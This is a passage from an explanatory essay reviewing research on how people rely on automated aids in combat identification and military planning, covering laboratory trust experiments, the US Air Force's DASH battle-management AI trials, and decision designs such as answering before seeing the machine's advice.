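Psychologists working on combat identification have studied machines with known error rates since about 2000. In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked 91 students whether a camouflaged soldier appeared in each of 226 pictures of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. Some students had an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. At every level of reliability, students relied on the aid when it was wrong more often than they ignored it when it was right.

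A year later, the same group reported nearly the opposite in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002). In three experiments with nearly 275 students, participants tended to rely on themselves when they should have used the aid. Whether people trust machines too much or too little evidently depends on how they encounter the advice, what they know of the machine's record and how well they think they are doing themselves.

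Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands studied a problem much like the one on the USS Gettysburg. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), 24 people used a simulated version of IFF for soldiers, which labelled people as "unknown" if they didn't reply. The researchers varied how reliable the device was and told half the participants its reliability. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out themselves.

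The form of the advice also matters. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people choose which unit should attack which target. The automation was right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in another. In the more reliable condition, its mistakes harmed people's decisions more when it recommended a choice than when it only organised the information. People probably examine the evidence more closely when they have to reach the decision themselves.

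Adam Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 2017) put 28 serving soldiers in a virtual environment where software highlighted possible human targets. Soldiers detected more targets with the software, especially at night, and were better at telling friend from enemy among the highlighted figures. When the software tended to highlight enemies more than friends, the soldiers became more willing to call a highlighted figure hostile. This is good evidence that an aid can help soldiers find targets, but the study compared soldiers with and without the software, so it didn't test whether soldiers using the software do better than the software alone.

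### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has run experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software developers work beside military crews in Las Vegas for about two weeks, building tools for the people who direct air battles. Psychologists from the Air Force Research Laboratory collect some of the data. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that AI in the first round made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

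In the second round, crews had to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, reports that the final demonstrations compared people using the tools with people working without them, and that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

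Major General Robert Claude was less enthusiastic, telling reporters that not all of the AI's plans were viable and that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be right, because matching human accuracy is a low standard if people's plans often fail too. Claude concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

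Checking every solution would be difficult. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each could check 60 an hour, about 1 percent of one tool's output. A crew needs only one good solution per problem, so it doesn't have to read all 300, but a person or a program has to choose which ones it sees.

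The third round, in September 2025, came closest to a direct contest between people and tools. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain planned whole operations, such as carrying out an air strike or protecting a drifting ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

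That comparison favours the machine because it sets the best of several tools against people in general. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said that the scenarios were deliberately outside the crews' normal training and that the organisers had put the crews under stress. The crews had to remember about 20 pages of new material, which the company behind the winning tool had carefully converted into a form its software could use. Weather, which had caused trouble in the previous round, entered the scenarios only when an organiser announced it manually.

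Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is large. To check the best tool's plans, people whose own plans failed about half the time would have to find the three bad ones in every hundred. They might manage it, since spotting a flaw can be easier than making a plan, but the published results don't show whether they did. The results also don't include a score for people working with that tool.

Later rounds have added little about errors. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that decisions were again faster in a combined experiment in May 2026, and that the analysis was still under way in July. In September, Space Force and Air Force personnel worked as one crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes data on their workload but gives no error rate.

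An error in these trials is a plan that wouldn't work. The planners start from a target that has already been identified, so a workable plan to bomb the school at Minab could have counted as valid. DASH provides useful evidence about speed and planning, but almost none about friendly fire.

### Designs that might help

Operators who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's have at least thought about the target, but this is a weak defence against bad advice. Participants in both Holbrook's and Horowitz and Kahn's experiments answered first, and many still followed bad advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the practice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This improves decisions when the person is a better judge than the machine, but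 makes them worse when the machine is better. Answering first also gives the army a record of what its operators would have decided alone, which it needs to know whether the machine helps.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither displaying the AI's confidence nor providing explanations made a significant difference to team performance. Yet Wang and colleagues' participants and the West Point cadets both used information about reliability sensibly. These results are compatible because a confidence figure helps only if it is lower when the machine is wrong.

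Heather Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, in *Beyond Identity* (2011), found that people relied on a combat identification aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the target's identity and the aid's reliability than when the two appeared separately. An operator with only a few seconds to decide may not look at a second display.

In a study by Bahner and colleagues, 24 participants checked an aid more carefully after they had seen it fail. The cadets' results fit this, but neither study measured wrong shots. Experience on the job may not be enough to teach this caution. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not announced. Years of flying with reliable equipment may have taught them to trust it.

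The best evidence for sending people only the doubtful cases comes from medicine. In *Combining the Strengths of Radiologists and AI for Breast Cancer Screening* (2022), Christian Leibig and colleagues used past mammograms to simulate a system in which the AI decided the cases it classified with high confidence and radiologists read the rest. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but in the simulation the combination outperformed both. It found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the average radiologist did and raised fewer false alarms, while the AI handled 63 percent of the examinations.

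Agarwal and colleagues similarly think it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's evidence with their own correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance. The average effect in those experiments was positive, at +0.22, but with so few experiments the true effect could well be negative.

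A weapon that used this design would attack whenever the machine's confidence was high, so nobody would check its high-confidence mistakes. An army could instead let the machine dismiss objects that it classified as friendly with high confidence, and require a person to approve every attack. The operator would have fewer objects to examine and more time for each. The army would miss some targets, because nobody would look at an enemy that the machine had wrongly dismissed.

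### From the laboratory to combat

The mechanisms found in these experiments probably apply to soldiers, but the exact rates probably don't. Students, online volunteers, radiologists and cadets all use machine advice imperfectly, so it would be surprising if soldiers didn't. How often people defer to a machine depends on the task. People who had to remember a mark they had glimpsed deferred to a guessing robot in about two thirds of disagreements. The cadets, who could check the aircraft against a guide, accepted perhaps a tenth of the advice that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

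The laboratory results look too pessimistic for several reasons. A trained operator knows the equipment, can often call someone else, and will eventually hear about some mistakes. Participants in Holbrook's experiments never learned that the robot was wrong half the time, but a crew would probably stop trusting such a machine within days.

Other differences between the experiments and combat make the results look too optimistic. Participants were rested and safe, and they lost nothing by making a mistake, whereas an operator who wrongly refuses to fire may die. Participants also saw machine errors often, and people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare, as they are with a good weapon. Half the targets in the drone experiments were enemies, but almost every aircraft near a Patriot battery in 2003 was friendly.

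The experiments also usually let people choose either answer, whereas an operator with a veto can't attack anything the machine didn't select. Results on overall accuracy are therefore less useful to an army for learning about wrong attacks than for judging whether the whole arrangement is worth having.

An army could fill most of these gaps by testing its own crews alone, the machine alone, and the two together in a simulator. The main obstacle is the size of the trial. If the machine attacks 1 percent of friendly tracks and the team attacks half a percent, the trial needs about 4,700 friendly tracks in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Twenty crews could cover that number with about 235 tracks each, or somewhat more, because one crew's mistakes tend to resemble each other.
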